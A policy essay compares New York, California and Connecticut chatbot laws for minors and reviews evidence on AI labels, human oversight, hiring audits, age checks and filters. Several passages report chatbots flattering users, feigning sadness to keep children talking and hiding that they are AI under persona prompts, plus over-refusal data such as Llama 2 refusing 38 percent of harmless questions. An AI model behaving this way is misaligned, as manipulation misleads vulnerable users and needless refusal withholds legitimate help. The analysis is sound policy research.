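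New York already required companion chatbots to disclose that they are machines and to have a crisis protocol. The new law covers many more products, because it applies to any generative tool that holds a conversation and adapts its responses to the user, including ChatGPT as well as virtual-partner apps. Tools for customer service, research or technical help are exempt only if they cannot respond on other topics. The shoe shop's support chat would therefore lose its exemption if customers could get it to discuss their relationships, which is quite likely with a chatbot built on a general model. The shop would then have to check customers' ages or make sure the chat had none of the twelve features.

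The laws also differ on how to treat users of unknown age. A New York provider may offer the listed features only if it has used an approved method to establish that the user is not a minor. It can accept a user's word that she is a child, but not that she is an adult. *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care* (Brinsa, 2026) describes this as giving every user the child's version until proven an adult. California providers can either determine users' ages or give everyone most of the children's protections. In Connecticut, a provider can treat users as adults until it has reason to believe otherwise, for example because a user mentions her seventh-grade teacher. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 5 in Five*, Connecticut requires providers to remind minors every hour, and adults every three hours, that a chatbot is not human, and some companies may simply give everyone the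 hourly reminders.

### Why the standard of care matters most

Language models generate text partly at random, so no provider can guarantee that a chatbot will never flatter anyone. Suppose a New York provider's tool gives children a million answers a week, and one in 10,000 is flattering. If a court counted each flattering answer as a violation, the maximum penalty for one week would be $2.5 million. The law doesn't define how to count violations, and an attorney general would be unlikely to sue over every such answer. But the provider could not defend itself by showing that it had done everything a careful company would do.

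A California provider with the same error rate could make that defence, because the law requires it to take reasonable measures against "excessive praise or flattery that is disproportionate to the context". If it lost, and each of the hundred answers had gone to a different child, the maximum penalty for negligence would be $500,000.

Connecticut's standard depends on what other companies do. The law relies on industry standards without naming them, and if most companies do little, a provider can comply by doing slightly more. As in the Walters defamation case, a large company may also help set the standard a court applies to it. Connecticut's measures can improve without a new law, but only after somebody establishes good practice and it spreads.

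The final text of the Connecticut law is also weaker than some descriptions of it, which call it a ban on chatbots foreseeably capable of harming children. According to a summary by the Connecticut General Assembly (2026), an earlier version barred companions "capable of" certain acts, such as encouraging self-harm. Almost any language model can encourage self-harm under some prompt, so a strict reading of that version could have kept nearly all companion chatbots away from minors.

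### One homework assistant under three laws

A company sells families a homework assistant with a memory function. On Monday, a 12-year-old girl mentions in a biology exercise that she is allergic to peanuts. On Thursday, she says she failed a maths test and feels stupid. The assistant comforts her and suggests practising fractions by scaling up a recipe for peanut butter biscuits.

New York's law covers the assistant because the assistant can talk about more than homework. The assistant may answer the girl's remark, since the ban on emotional content doesn't cover direct responses to what a user says. It could tell her that many people struggle with fractions and offer to go through the test. It must not say that it feels sad for her, because that suggests human emotions, or call her the cleverest girl in her class. Calling itself her tutor might also be unlawful, since the law forbids a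 chatbot to imply a professional relationship with the user. The company could probably avoid a ban on "personal opinions" by having the assistant say that a paragraph needs evidence instead of "I think this paragraph is weak", but that change would do little for the girl.

The allergy warning is a more serious problem. New York bans the use of health information that a minor gave more than twelve hours ago or in any earlier session, and makes no exception for safety. The assistant therefore can't use on Thursday what the girl told it on Monday. To work around this, the company could have the assistant warn everyone about common allergens, or ask about allergies at the start of each session that involves food. It could also let a parent enter the allergy in the account settings, since the ban covers only information "acquired from the user". A court might not accept that distinction if the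 parent and child share an account.

California's law covers the assistant only if it counts as a companion chatbot, which its comforting manner and memory make likely. Memory of past conversations must be off until a parent turns it on, but the law doesn't count information needed for the child's safety as memory, so the assistant can remember the girl's peanut allergy and warn her. It can also comfort her, as long as the company takes reasonable measures to stop it from encouraging her to rely on it for emotional support or from claiming a special understanding of her. By default, she can use it for only an hour at a time and two hours a day, which could cut her off while she is revising for an exam. Only a parent can change these limits.

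Connecticut's law might not apply, because it exempts tools used only for education and not marketed as companions, although the company would have to argue that comforting a child is part of education. If the law applies, it allows the warning and ordinary comfort. Excessive praise violates it only as part of a manipulative technique intended to keep the child talking, and that intent is hard for a regulator to prove when nobody deliberately trained the model to flatter.

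A ban suits behaviour that no child benefits from, such as sexual conversation or advice to keep secrets from parents. Comfort, praise and memory can help or harm a child depending on the amount and the context, so a duty of reasonable care suits them better. New York could keep its approach and fix the allergy problem by copying California's exception for the child's safety.

### The sponsors' reasons and the industry's objections

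LaCasse reports in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* that at the signing on 28 October, Governor Kathy Hochul read from a letter by a California mother whose 16-year-old son had died by suicide after long conversations with a chatbot. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill* reports that Assemblymember Alex Bores, a sponsor, cited the death of Adam Raine when the bill passed. The sponsors' memorandum, as Brinsa describes it, also objects to chatbots that pretend to be sad when a child wants to leave. A company that measures time spent in its app may see this behavior as a success.

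These are good reasons to ban particular features instead of waiting for each company to decide whether they are risky. An attorney general can prove many of the violations from a transcript, without expert testimony on what a careful company would have done. The broad definition also makes sense, because children don't switch to a different app when a conversation about homework turns to trouble at home.

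But many of the bans are hard to apply. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a data protection think tank, told the Associated Press that it is unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins" (ABC News, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, 2026). The attorney general can write rules to clarify the law, but providers have only until 1 January to prepare.

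Business groups objected earlier that the bill was too broad. In May, The Business Council's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* (2026) argued that it would cover educational and general-purpose tools and effectively ban minors from using them. CCIA (2026), a trade association of technology companies, had opposed the first version in February.

That version, New York State Senate's *S. 9051* (2026), would have forbidden chatbots to call themselves "I" or "me" in conversations with minors. It would also have let injured people sue, with a presumption that the chatbot had contributed to the harm if it had encouraged self-harm. Legislators removed both provisions and added the narrow exemption for research and technical help. They also made other parts stricter by banning flattery altogether, where the first version banned it only if a chatbot put it ahead of the user's safety, and by adding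 the condition that a customer service chatbot must be unable to discuss other topics.

The law may also face a constitutional challenge. Character.AI has already argued in court that the First Amendment protects its chatbots' words, and New York's bans on opinions and flattery restrict words. If higher courts accept the argument, the state would have to show strong reasons for each ban. It could probably justify the ban on encouraging suicide more easily than the ban on personal opinions. A court could strike down the ban on one feature and leave the other eleven in force, because the law allows its remaining parts to stand if one is invalidated.

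California's approach is also open to this objection. In 2024, a federal appeals court stopped the state from enforcing part of an older law that required online services to assess whether their design could expose children to harmful content. NetChoice, a trade group for internet companies, had argued that the assessments forced companies to give opinions on speech. SB 1119 concerns a company's own chatbot, not posts and videos by other people, so a court might treat it differently.

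### Companies' part in drafting exemptions

Companies can influence a duty more by narrowing its scope than by opposing it. In March 2026, Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* reported that bills in Colorado, Hawaii, Arizona, Georgia, Nebraska and Idaho closely resembled a law that Oregon had just passed, but added protections for companies. Google supported the bills in Hawaii, Nebraska and Arizona, and its representative suggested changes to the text at a hearing in Hawaii.

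| Change from Oregon's law | Argument for it | Whom it could leave unprotected |
|---|---|---|
| Five of the six bills exempted chatbots inside another service | None reported | Children who use an assistant inside a social network or search engine |
| All limited victims' lawsuits, some to the point of leaving enforcement to the attorney general alone | Private suits can be excessive or frivolous | Victims in states whose attorney general lacks staff |
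| Rules for children applied only under narrow conditions, such as "actual knowledge or reasonable certainty" of a user's age in Hawaii | Broader wording could push companies to collect more data | Children who use a chatbot without an account |

Critics think the similar wording reflects a coordinated campaign. The Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against large technology companies, told Transformer that lobbyists supply complete bills and then use other groups to create the appearance of local support. Koustubh Bagchi of the Chamber of Progress, a trade group whose members include Google and OpenAI, said he had not seen a model bill but that Google had been consistent about what it wanted. Google and the sponsors did not answer Transformer's questions about its role. Similar wording is weak evidence of who wrote a bill because legislators often copy each other's laws. However, the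 hearing in Hawaii shows that Google took part openly.

Exemptions should be judged on their merits, whoever proposed them. The one for chatbots inside another service is hard to justify, because a child faces the same risk from a chatbot in a social network as from one in a separate app. Limits on lawsuits involve a real trade-off, but only if the attorney general has the means to enforce the law. Colorado budgeted for less than half a post to enforce its law on automated decisions. The Chamber of Progress fairly objects that a provider can't be certain someone is a minor without learning more about them. It made this objection even to Hawaii's narrow wording.

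Companies and campaigners also work together. According to the California State Assembly, SB 1119 and a parallel bill drew on a ballot initiative that OpenAI and Common Sense Media, which reviews technology for children, later paused. Common Sense Media helped the New York attorney general develop that state's bill, according to the New York State Senate's *State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Introduces Bill to Protect Minors from AI Chatbots*. The group therefore helped to shape both the strictest list of bans and the law that leaves the most to companies' judgement.

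Connecticut's final law exempts a company that supplies a model to another business, to the extent that the supplier does not "solely" determine the use, the interface or the setting in which people encounter the chatbot. If the homework company builds its assistant on a licensed model, the model's developer has no duty under these rules, even if the flattery comes from the model's training.

### Letting companies write their own plan

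A legislature that cannot predict every harm can require companies to look for harms themselves. Under management-based regulation, each company identifies its own risks, writes a plan to control them, follows the plan and lets someone check its records. Coglianese and Crum favour this approach for AI. American meat plants already follow it. They must identify where contamination could occur, set limits such as a minimum cooking temperature, monitor those limits, and record what they did when a batch failed to meet them.

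SB 1119 is the closest of the three laws to this model, although it also contains fixed rules such as the one-hour limit. Before release, the provider must assess foreseeable physical or financial harm, severe psychological harm, serious intrusions on privacy, and illegal discrimination. It must describe its tests, name any child safety experts who helped develop them, and, if it relied only on public benchmarks, explain why. It must then take measures that reasonably reduce the risks it found. A large provider needs an independent audit by 2029 and every two years after that.

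A purely management-based law would not mention memory or praise. The homework company would have to notice for itself that forgetting an allergy is dangerous. It is well placed to do so because it knows that its fractions exercises include recipes, whereas a legislator in New York might never have thought of that risk. But the company also has a reason to overlook dependence, since children who rely on the assistant are likely to keep their subscriptions. If the company leaves dependence out of its plan, an auditor who checks only whether it followed the plan will find nothing wrong. SB 1119 reduces this danger by listing fourteen behaviours that every provider must take reasonable measures to prevent.

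Management duties also favour large companies, which can spread the cost of lawyers and testers over more users. California exempts providers with less than $500 million in yearly revenue from audits until 2032. This saves small firms money, but the exemption depends on revenue rather than risk, so a companion app with two million lonely teenage users could easily qualify.

### When should a company send an alert?

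A duty to warn parents or emergency services depends on how often the software's flags are right. The earlier example assumed a million users, of whom 0.15 percent were at risk, and a program that finds 90 percent of the people at risk and wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else. Only about 12 percent of the flags in that example were right.

The provider could add a second check, in which trained staff read each flagged conversation before the provider alerts anyone outside. If the staff confirm 90 percent of the correct alerts and 5 percent of the false ones, the check removes most of the false alerts.

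| | First check only | With staff review |
|---|---|---|
| Correct alerts | 1,350 | 1,215 |
| False alerts | 9,985 | 499 |
| Share of alerts that are right | 12% | 71% |
| People at risk who get no alert | 150 | 285 |

The second check almost doubles the number of at-risk people the system misses. It also requires about 945 hours of work a week (11,335 flags at five minutes each), or 27 full-time employees. They would read the private conversations of nearly 10,000 people who were never at risk.

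A second model would be cheaper than staff, but it may repeat the first program's mistakes, such as flagging a pupil who is writing an essay about *Romeo and Juliet*. If it confirmed 30 percent of the false alerts instead of 5 percent, almost 3,000 false alerts would be left, and only 29 percent of the remaining alerts would be right.

A larger share of alerts are false when fewer users are at risk. A homework assistant probably has fewer conversations about suicide than ChatGPT. If the rate were a tenth as high, only 1.3 percent of the alerts from the first check would be correct. Even after staff review, about four in five of the remaining alerts would be false.

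Legislators can match the required response to the strength of the evidence. A first flag could lead to a gentler answer and a hotline number, while a call to a parent should require a second check. California's law broadly follows this pattern. A provider must notify a linked parent or connect the child directly to a crisis line only when it determines that there is a "credible and imminent threat." It may not choose to notify the parent if that would risk serious harm to the child.

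If a law set only a minimum detection rate, providers could comply by flagging far more people, because only missed cases would count against them. A better rule would require providers to measure both missed cases and people wrongly flagged, and to justify the balance they chose between the two.

### One year of a compliance file

Compliance mostly involves deciding who is responsible, testing, keeping records and correcting faults. The table shows what the homework company's file might contain from July 2027 to June 2028 under California's law. The numbers are examples, because SB 1119 sets no pass marks.

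| Part of the file | Contents for the allergy, praise and self-harm risks |
|---|---|
| Owner | A named manager with the power to delay a release, and a deputy |
| Tests | 300 recipes and experiments for children with known allergies; 200 simulated conversations with an unhappy child; messages with direct and indirect signs of self-harm |
| Thresholds | No missed allergy; disproportionate praise in at most 2 conversations; a minimum detection rate and a maximum false alarm rate for self-harm |
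| Logs | Versions of the model and its instructions, test results, changes to parents' settings, alerts and who reviewed them |
| Reviews | A monthly meeting on complaints, alerts and near misses |
| Fixes | Each fault with its cause, the change made, the new test result and the date |
| Audit | An index that lets an outsider trace each risk from the assessment to a test and a fix |

The company has to choose the thresholds before it sees the results. If it ran 300 tests without a missed allergy, it could be about 95 percent confident that the true failure rate is below 1 percent. Even that rate may be too high for a severe allergy. The company could reduce the risk further by having ordinary software compare every recipe with the child's list of allergens, so that a warning doesn't depend on the model.

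In July, the owner signs the risk assessment and the company publishes its child safety policy. In October, a father reports that the assistant suggested a satay sauce to his son, who is allergic to peanuts. The company must have a public channel for such reports. The company finds that the software searched recipes for "peanut" and missed "groundnut oil", so it adds other names for each allergen and repeats all 300 tests. The son didn't eat the sauce, but the company records this near miss as seriously as an injury because the same fault could have caused one.

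The company must test its controls with representative samples of children and parents by 1 January 2028. If half the parents can't find the memory setting, the company has to redesign it, however well it works.

In February, the model's developer announces a new version. If the new version materially changes how the assistant performs, the company needs a new risk assessment before it switches. The company repeats the tests and finds disproportionate praise in 9 of the 200 conversations, above the limit of 2. The owner postpones the switch while the company rewrites the assistant's instructions. This takes three weeks, during which the company may have to pay for two versions of the model. The owner needs enough authority to enforce the delay, since sales staff will probably want the newer model immediately.

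The company must also keep some conversations on file. If it learns that a child has died or seriously hurt herself because of conversations with the assistant, it must keep for at least three years any record that indicates serious self-harm or the risk of it. It must also notify a parent where practicable. The company can delete ordinary conversations sooner, which limits how much private material could leak.

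In June, someone from outside the product team picks twenty entries from the file and checks whether the company did what is recorded in them. The company is probably too small to need a formal audit before 2032, but a school or an insurer may ask for one. A large provider must send the attorney general a summary within 30 business days of receiving its audit report, and publish a shorter one within 90 days. The attorney general can get the full report only for cause.

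A good file can help show that the company took reasonable measures, but it can also be used as evidence against the company. If the owner had recorded the excessive praise in February and released the new version anyway, a prosecutor could argue that the violation was intentional. If that argument succeeded, the maximum penalty for 10,000 affected children would rise from $50 million to $150 million. Some companies may respond by testing less or writing down less. That is also risky in California, because a provider that skips the assessment breaks the law even if no child is harmed.

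## Do the required measures work, and what harm can they do?

A company can pass every compliance check and still protect nobody if the required measures don't work. Some rules took effect before anyone knew whether the measures they require work. The EU's duty to tell people that they are talking to a machine began to apply on 2 August 2026, two days after a direct test of such a notice ended.

### Telling people they are talking to a machine

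Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) ran that test in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, in which British adults talked to a chatbot that argued for a policy. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had people discuss a real quarrel with a chatbot that always took their side. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed Americans a written argument for a policy. In *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026) had German students exchange personal questions and answers with a stranger. All four studies assigned the labels at random.

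| Study | Participants | Label | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | 1,500 | "AI-generated" | Opinions moved 13.1 points out of 100, against 12.6 without a label |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | 2,610 | "This chatbot is AI, not human" | No detectable change in trust or in how right people felt |
| Gallegos and colleagues | 1,601 | Written by an expert AI model | No significant change in persuasion |
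| Kleinert and colleagues | 334 | The partner is an AI | Average closeness of 3.72, against 4.17 for partners labelled human |

The chatbot labels probably had so little effect because they told people what they already knew. In the British experiment, at least 98 percent of every group knew they had talked to an AI, and almost 30 percent of those who saw no label remembered seeing one.

Labeling a chatbot as AI matters more where people could mistake it for a person. Kleinert and colleagues found that students felt less close to a partner they believed was an AI, even when a human had written the answers. This supports a ban on chatbots that pose as people, since users can feel closer to them than they otherwise might. But the students still felt about one point closer to a supposed AI partner after the exchange than before it, so disclosure does not prevent attachment.

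A provider also can't rely on the model to disclose that it is AI. *Disclosure By Design* (2026) found that, when asked, models disclosed this less often if they had been given a long description of a character to play. An explicit instruction to disclose helped some models more than others. A fixed banner outside the conversation avoids this problem.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also tested a fuller notice, which quoted the chatbot's instructions, including one to hide that it was trying to persuade. This cut the change in opinion by about half, to 6.3 points. Participants also rated the chatbot as colder and more manipulative, and wanted stronger penalties for the campaign behind it. A health authority that used a chatbot to encourage vaccination might lose support in the same way. The notice works only if the company describes the chatbot's instructions truthfully, so a regulator would need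 the power to check them.

Warnings about flattery were less successful. Ibrahim and colleagues told some participants that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. Those participants trusted it slightly less, but they were just as convinced they were right and no more willing to make peace. A provider could display such a warning and appear to have dealt with sycophancy while its users remain as exposed as before. Changing how the model responds is a more promising remedy.

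### Reminders and lonely users

Several states also require companion chatbots to repeat the notice during long conversations. In a 2026 opinion paper, the American researchers Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo argue that this could do harm (summarised in UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*). They point out that people in relationships with chatbots already know they are talking to a machine, and that many confide in it because it won't judge or tease them. Confiding tends to deepen attachment, so reminders meant to weaken the attachment could strengthen it.

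Their more serious concern is that a reminder may cause distress by making an isolated person feel more alone. In an extreme case, it might encourage someone to think of dying as a way to join the chatbot. They cite the final message of a young person who expressed such a wish and died by suicide.

Interviews support parts of this argument. Most of the Replika users in *Digital Companionship* (2025) described emotional ties to the chatbot at least as strong as those with people, though they knew it was artificial. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) found sadness and distress among users who depended on a companion chatbot. But neither study tested reminders, and one final message cannot show that a reminder would have made things worse. Several laws now require recurring reminders in companion apps, but nobody appears to have published a trial of such reminders.

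Supporters of disclosure have two good replies. First, people have a right to know, however it makes them feel. In *Crisis-line workers' perspectives on AI in suicide prevention*, staff and volunteers wanted people who text a crisis line to know whether a human is answering so that they can decide whether to continue. Second, reminders can be used with other measures. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners* suggests combining repeated disclosure with limits on the interaction itself.

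Companies could settle much of the dispute by randomly varying the wording and timing of reminders, then measuring users' distress and chatbot use. Until they do, a sensible rule would let a provider delay a reminder while someone is in crisis. New York and California set three-hour intervals regardless of what the user is saying when a reminder is due.

### Human reviewers who follow the machine

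Laws that require human oversight assume that a reviewer will notice when a tool is wrong. In 2025, Kyra Wilson and colleagues at the University of Washington asked 528 people to choose among job candidates, with or without simulated AI recommendations. People who had no recommendations, or unbiased ones, chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When the recommendations favoured one race, people favoured it too, up to 90 percent of the time.

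Wrong AI suggestions can also mislead experts. In a 2023 study by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists assessed mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. The least experienced were right about 80 percent of the time when the suggestion was correct and about 20 percent when it was wrong. Among the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82 percent to 45 percent.

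Training users has had disappointing results. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, 44 doctors diagnosed written cases with help from a language model after completing 20 hours of training on AI. Those given some deliberately wrong advice scored 73 percent, compared with 85 percent for those given none. Brit Puppart and Jaan Aru (2025) gave Estonian pupils a short lesson on ChatGPT's weaknesses. The lesson did not stop them from accepting wrong answers, and it made them reject more correct ones. With only 36 pupils, the study is weak evidence, but it shows why a rule should not treat a completed course as proof of competent oversight.

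Design changes have worked better. Zana Buçinca and colleagues (2021) found that people followed an AI's wrong advice less often when the software made them think first, for example by asking for their own decision before showing the AI's. Participants disliked the designs that helped them most, so a vendor that wants satisfied customers has a reason not to offer those designs. The recruiter could apply the same idea by scoring a sample of applications, including some that the tool ranked near the bottom, before she opens the ranking.

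AI advice can still help people make better decisions. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) found that talking to a model improved average accuracy on questions with a right answer, even though the model was measurably sycophantic. Talking to the model also made people more confident in their choices. In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues combined the results of 106 experiments and found that people with AI did better than people alone, but on average worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone. A tool may therefore improve an employer's decisions overall even if reviewers miss most of its mistakes.

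Legal and policy scholar Ben Green reviewed 41 policies on government algorithms in 2022 and concluded that human oversight gives agencies a reason to adopt flawed systems and someone else to blame when they fail. Green wants agencies to show evidence that oversight works before they rely on it. An employer could test its oversight by inserting a few deliberately wrong candidate rankings and counting how many its recruiters correct.

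Review after a complaint may work better than routine approval, because an applicant who objects gives the reviewer a reason to doubt the result and often provides new facts. Colorado's law relies on this kind of review.

### New York City's bias audits

The best-studied audit requirement for AI is New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023. According to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, employers may not use an automated hiring tool unless it has had a bias audit within the past year. They must also publish information about the audit and notify candidates. The audit must compare how applicants of each sex and race fare, but the law sets no pass mark, so an employer can keep using a tool even if its published audit shows large disparities.

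Few employers have published an audit. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) reports only 19 in the law's first six months. Lucas Wright and colleagues (2024) had students search the websites of 391 employers and found audits from 18. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) reports 116 audits found by November 2024, after hundreds of hours of searching. Those audits covered about 2 percent of the Fortune 500.

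The missing audits don't prove that the other employers broke the law. Consumer Reports' *New Research* explains that the law covers a tool only if its output is the sole or most important factor in a decision, or overrides other conclusions. Employers judge this for themselves. The recruiter's company could say that the ranking was one factor among several and publish nothing, and an outsider could hardly disprove that claim. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance" because nobody can tell whether a missing audit is lawful or a violation.

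Published audits may understate how often tools fail the four-fifths rule. In the audits that Wright and colleagues collected, 96 percent of the 386 ratios between groups were above 0.8, the rule's threshold. But employers with poor results have an incentive to decide that the law doesn't cover them, and Gerchick and colleagues found that missing data about applicants could hide many failures. Suppose a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.84, and rejects 20 other people who didn't state their sex. If all 20 were women, the women's rate would fall from 42 to 35 percent, and the ratio to 0.70.

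The required measure can also miss how employers use a tool. For tools that give scores, the audit reports what share of each group scored above the median. Suppose 30 of the recruiter's 60 male applicants and 20 of her 40 female applicants did so. The audit would show a ratio of 1. But the 20 applications she read came from 15 men and 5 women, which is 25% of the men and 12.5% of the women, a ratio of 0.5.

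Better access would let an auditor find such problems. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the city's rules leave the auditor to work out how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

| What the auditor receives | What the auditor can verify | What remains hidden |
|---|---|---|
| The employer's website | Whether a notice and an audit summary are there | Tools the employer never mentions |
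| Totals from the employer or vendor | The arithmetic of the ratios | Missing or favourably chosen data |
| Individual applications and results | Ratios at the cut-off that recruiters really use | Why the tool preferred one applicant |
| Permission to run the tool | Its response to paired applications with different names | Instructions that recruiters change later |

An auditor can learn a lot without seeing inside a model, though a new instruction or model version can make the results outdated.

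Weak enforcement made these faults worse. In December 2025, the state comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the city's enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). A company blog, *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, reports that city staff had checked 32 companies and found one problem, while the state's auditors found at least 17. It also reports that the city received two complaints in two years, and that only three of the auditors' 12 test calls to complain reached the right place. Relying on complaints suits this law badly, because applicants can't complain about a tool they don't know about.

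DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the city promised to adopt most of the comptroller's recommendations. Gerchick and colleagues suggest a standard format and a central archive, which would preserve old audits that some employers now replace with new ones at the same web address. Even a flawed public audit gives applicants more information than they got in the Workday case, where legal privilege kept the company's bias tests secret. The danger is that employers will present an audit as proof of fairness, although Local Law 144 does not require an audit to prove that.

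### Age checks near the limit

Age checks make most of their mistakes close to the age limit, where the law needs them to be accurate. In 2024, NIST tested software that estimates age from a face. On a large set of visa photos, the best program was off by an average of 3.1 years, down from 4.3 years a decade earlier. Errors were almost always larger for women. In 2025, early results from Australia's official trial showed that face scans estimated age to within 18 months in 85 percent of cases.

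A company can add a safety margin by accepting only people who look well over 18. Suppose a program's estimates follow a bell curve around the true age, with a standard deviation of two years. The table shows how many people it would treat as adults.

| True age | Must look at least 18 | Must look at least 21 |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | 31% | 2% |
| 19 | 69% | 16% |
| 23 | 99% | 84% |

The margin stops nearly all 17-year-olds, but it also turns away most 19-year-olds, who must then show an identity document or use the children's version. Adults without a passport or driving licence may have no way to correct the error.

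Chatbot providers can also estimate age from how people use an account, as OpenAI has done since early 2026. The Wall Street Journal reported that year that OpenAI's system had at one point classed about 12 percent of minors as adults. A minor classed as an adult would get the adult version. Most users don't have to do anything under this method, but the provider must analyse everyone's behaviour, including that of adults who would rather not be profiled.

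Checking identity documents is more accurate, but it is more dangerous to store them. In October 2025, the chat service Discord said hackers had accessed images of about 70,000 users' identity documents through a supplier, many of them from people appealing an age decision. A company can reduce this risk by using an outside service that confirms only that someone is over 18, and the European Commission has developed an app that works this way. The remaining risk depends on whether the outside service actually deletes the data it receives.

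People often evade age checks. When Britain began requiring them for pornography in July 2025, Proton, which sells software that hides a user's location, reported that sign-ups had risen by more than 1,400 percent. Some people passed Discord's face scan with pictures of a video game character. David Lang and colleagues (2025) studied internet searches in American states that had introduced age checks for pornography. Searches for the largest site that complied fell by 51 percent, while searches for a large site that didn't comply rose by 48 percent. The search data cannot show how many of the people searching were children, since adults also avoid showing identity documents.

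Defenders reply that an age check can protect many children even if the most determined get around it, as with alcohol sales. Evidence from Australia gives this view some support. Platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts within weeks of the country's ban on social media for under-16s, which began in December 2025. But a child may have several accounts and can open new ones, so this figure is a poor measure of how many children stopped using the services.

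The harm from a wrong age estimate depends on what the chatbot then allows or refuses. An adult loses little if it refuses sexual role-play, but may lose a source of help if it won't discuss suicide at all. Providers could accept less accurate age checks if the children's version were good enough for an adult to use.

### Refusals, filters and sudden changes

A filter can block harmless questions as well as miss dangerous ones. In 2023, Paul Röttger and colleagues wrote 250 harmless questions that sounded dangerous, such as how to "kill" a computer process. Llama 2, Meta's model at the time, fully refused 38 percent of them, while GPT-4 refused about 6 percent. Justin Cui and colleagues (2024) compared more than twenty models and found that those that refused harmful requests most often also tended to refuse harmless ones most often.

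Newer methods have weakened this trade-off. In early 2025, Anthropic tested filters designed to block questions about weapons such as nerve agents. The filters reduced the share of jailbreak attempts that succeeded from 86 percent to 4.4 percent. Refusals in ordinary conversations rose by 0.38 percentage points, too small a difference to distinguish from chance, but an increase of that size would still mean 380,000 extra refusals a day on a service with 100 million daily conversations. The filters also raised computing costs by almost 24 percent.

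Conversations about despair are harder to filter than questions about nerve agents, because a student, a worried friend and a person in danger may use the same words. Ryan McBain and colleagues at the research institute RAND (2025) put 30 questions about suicide to three chatbots, 100 times each. Google's Gemini often refused to give even general statistics. Refusing might be safe for the provider, but it does not help a parent who wants to understand the risk.

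A refusal can also harm the user. Steven Siddals and colleagues (2024) interviewed 19 people who had used chatbots for their mental health, and some said a scripted safety message had felt like rejection when they were most vulnerable. Interviews with people who chose to use chatbots cannot show how often this happens. But they support a rule based on the whole reply, since a chatbot can withhold dangerous details and still listen, ask a question and offer a crisis line. In 2025, OpenAI began training its models to give a safe partial answer in such cases instead of a flat refusal.

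Sudden safety changes can harm people who depend on a tool. In February 2023, the month Italy blocked Replika partly to protect children, the app's maker removed sexual role-play. Many adult users described the change as losing a partner. *Chatbots as social companions* (2023) cites a case in which a sanction meant to protect children harmed chatbot users who were vulnerable to a mental health crisis. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) points out that relationships with chatbots, unlike most human relationships, change without warning or consent. These harms do not justify leaving a dangerous feature in place, but a regulator could require companies to give users notice and support where a short delay is safe. Doubao was able to offer both under China's rules when it closed its user-made characters.

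Strict filters may also push users towards tools with fewer safeguards. Lang and colleagues found that users shifted this way between pornography sites, and it would be easier with language models, since anyone with a good computer can run a free model at home and remove its protections. A lonely teenager is more likely to try another app. To find out whether users switch, researchers would have to follow them after a service turns them away, which neither the old provider nor the new one can do alone.

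### Costs, large firms and withdrawn products

Fixed compliance costs burden small companies most. The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system. Andrea Renda and colleagues estimated for the European Commission in 2021 that a company without one would pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set it up and about €71,000 a year to maintain it. At the upper estimate, a vendor with 50 clients would pay €6,600 per client to start, compared with €66 for a vendor with 5,000 clients. The estimate predates ChatGPT, and many companies already have such a system. The Act also lets very small companies use a simpler one.

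Nobody can yet measure how the Act's high-risk rules affect competition, because they don't apply until December 2027. The closest precedent is the EU's data protection regulation of 2018. Rebecca Janssen and colleagues (2022) studied 4.1 million apps in Google's store and found that the regulation led about a third to disappear and halved the number of new ones. Garrett Johnson and colleagues (2023) found that websites used 15 percent fewer outside technology suppliers soon after the regulation took effect, and that the market for these suppliers became 17 percent more concentrated, which mainly benefited Google. Neither study measured the value of better privacy, and some of the lost apps may have depended on misusing data. But given these findings, strict rules for chatbots would probably also favour large companies unless lawmakers reduce the fixed costs of compliance, for example by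 paying for test questions that any small vendor can use.

Some providers respond to regulation by withdrawing or withholding products. In July 2024, Meta kept a new model that could process images out of the EU, blaming unpredictable regulation. Character.AI stopped offering minors open-ended conversations in 2025, while it faced both lawsuits and new laws. Companies have an interest in blaming regulators, so their explanations are weak evidence of a rule's effects. A withdrawal may also be what lawmakers wanted, if the product was unsafe and the company could not fix it.

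Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT in 2023 shows what users lose when a useful tool becomes unavailable. David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries. The Italians' output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered, while use of software for bypassing internet blocks rose. The quick recovery suggests that the ban did little lasting economic damage, but also that many people got around it. Programmers are unusually good at that, but a pensioner or a small shop might have lost access until OpenAI restored the service about four weeks later.
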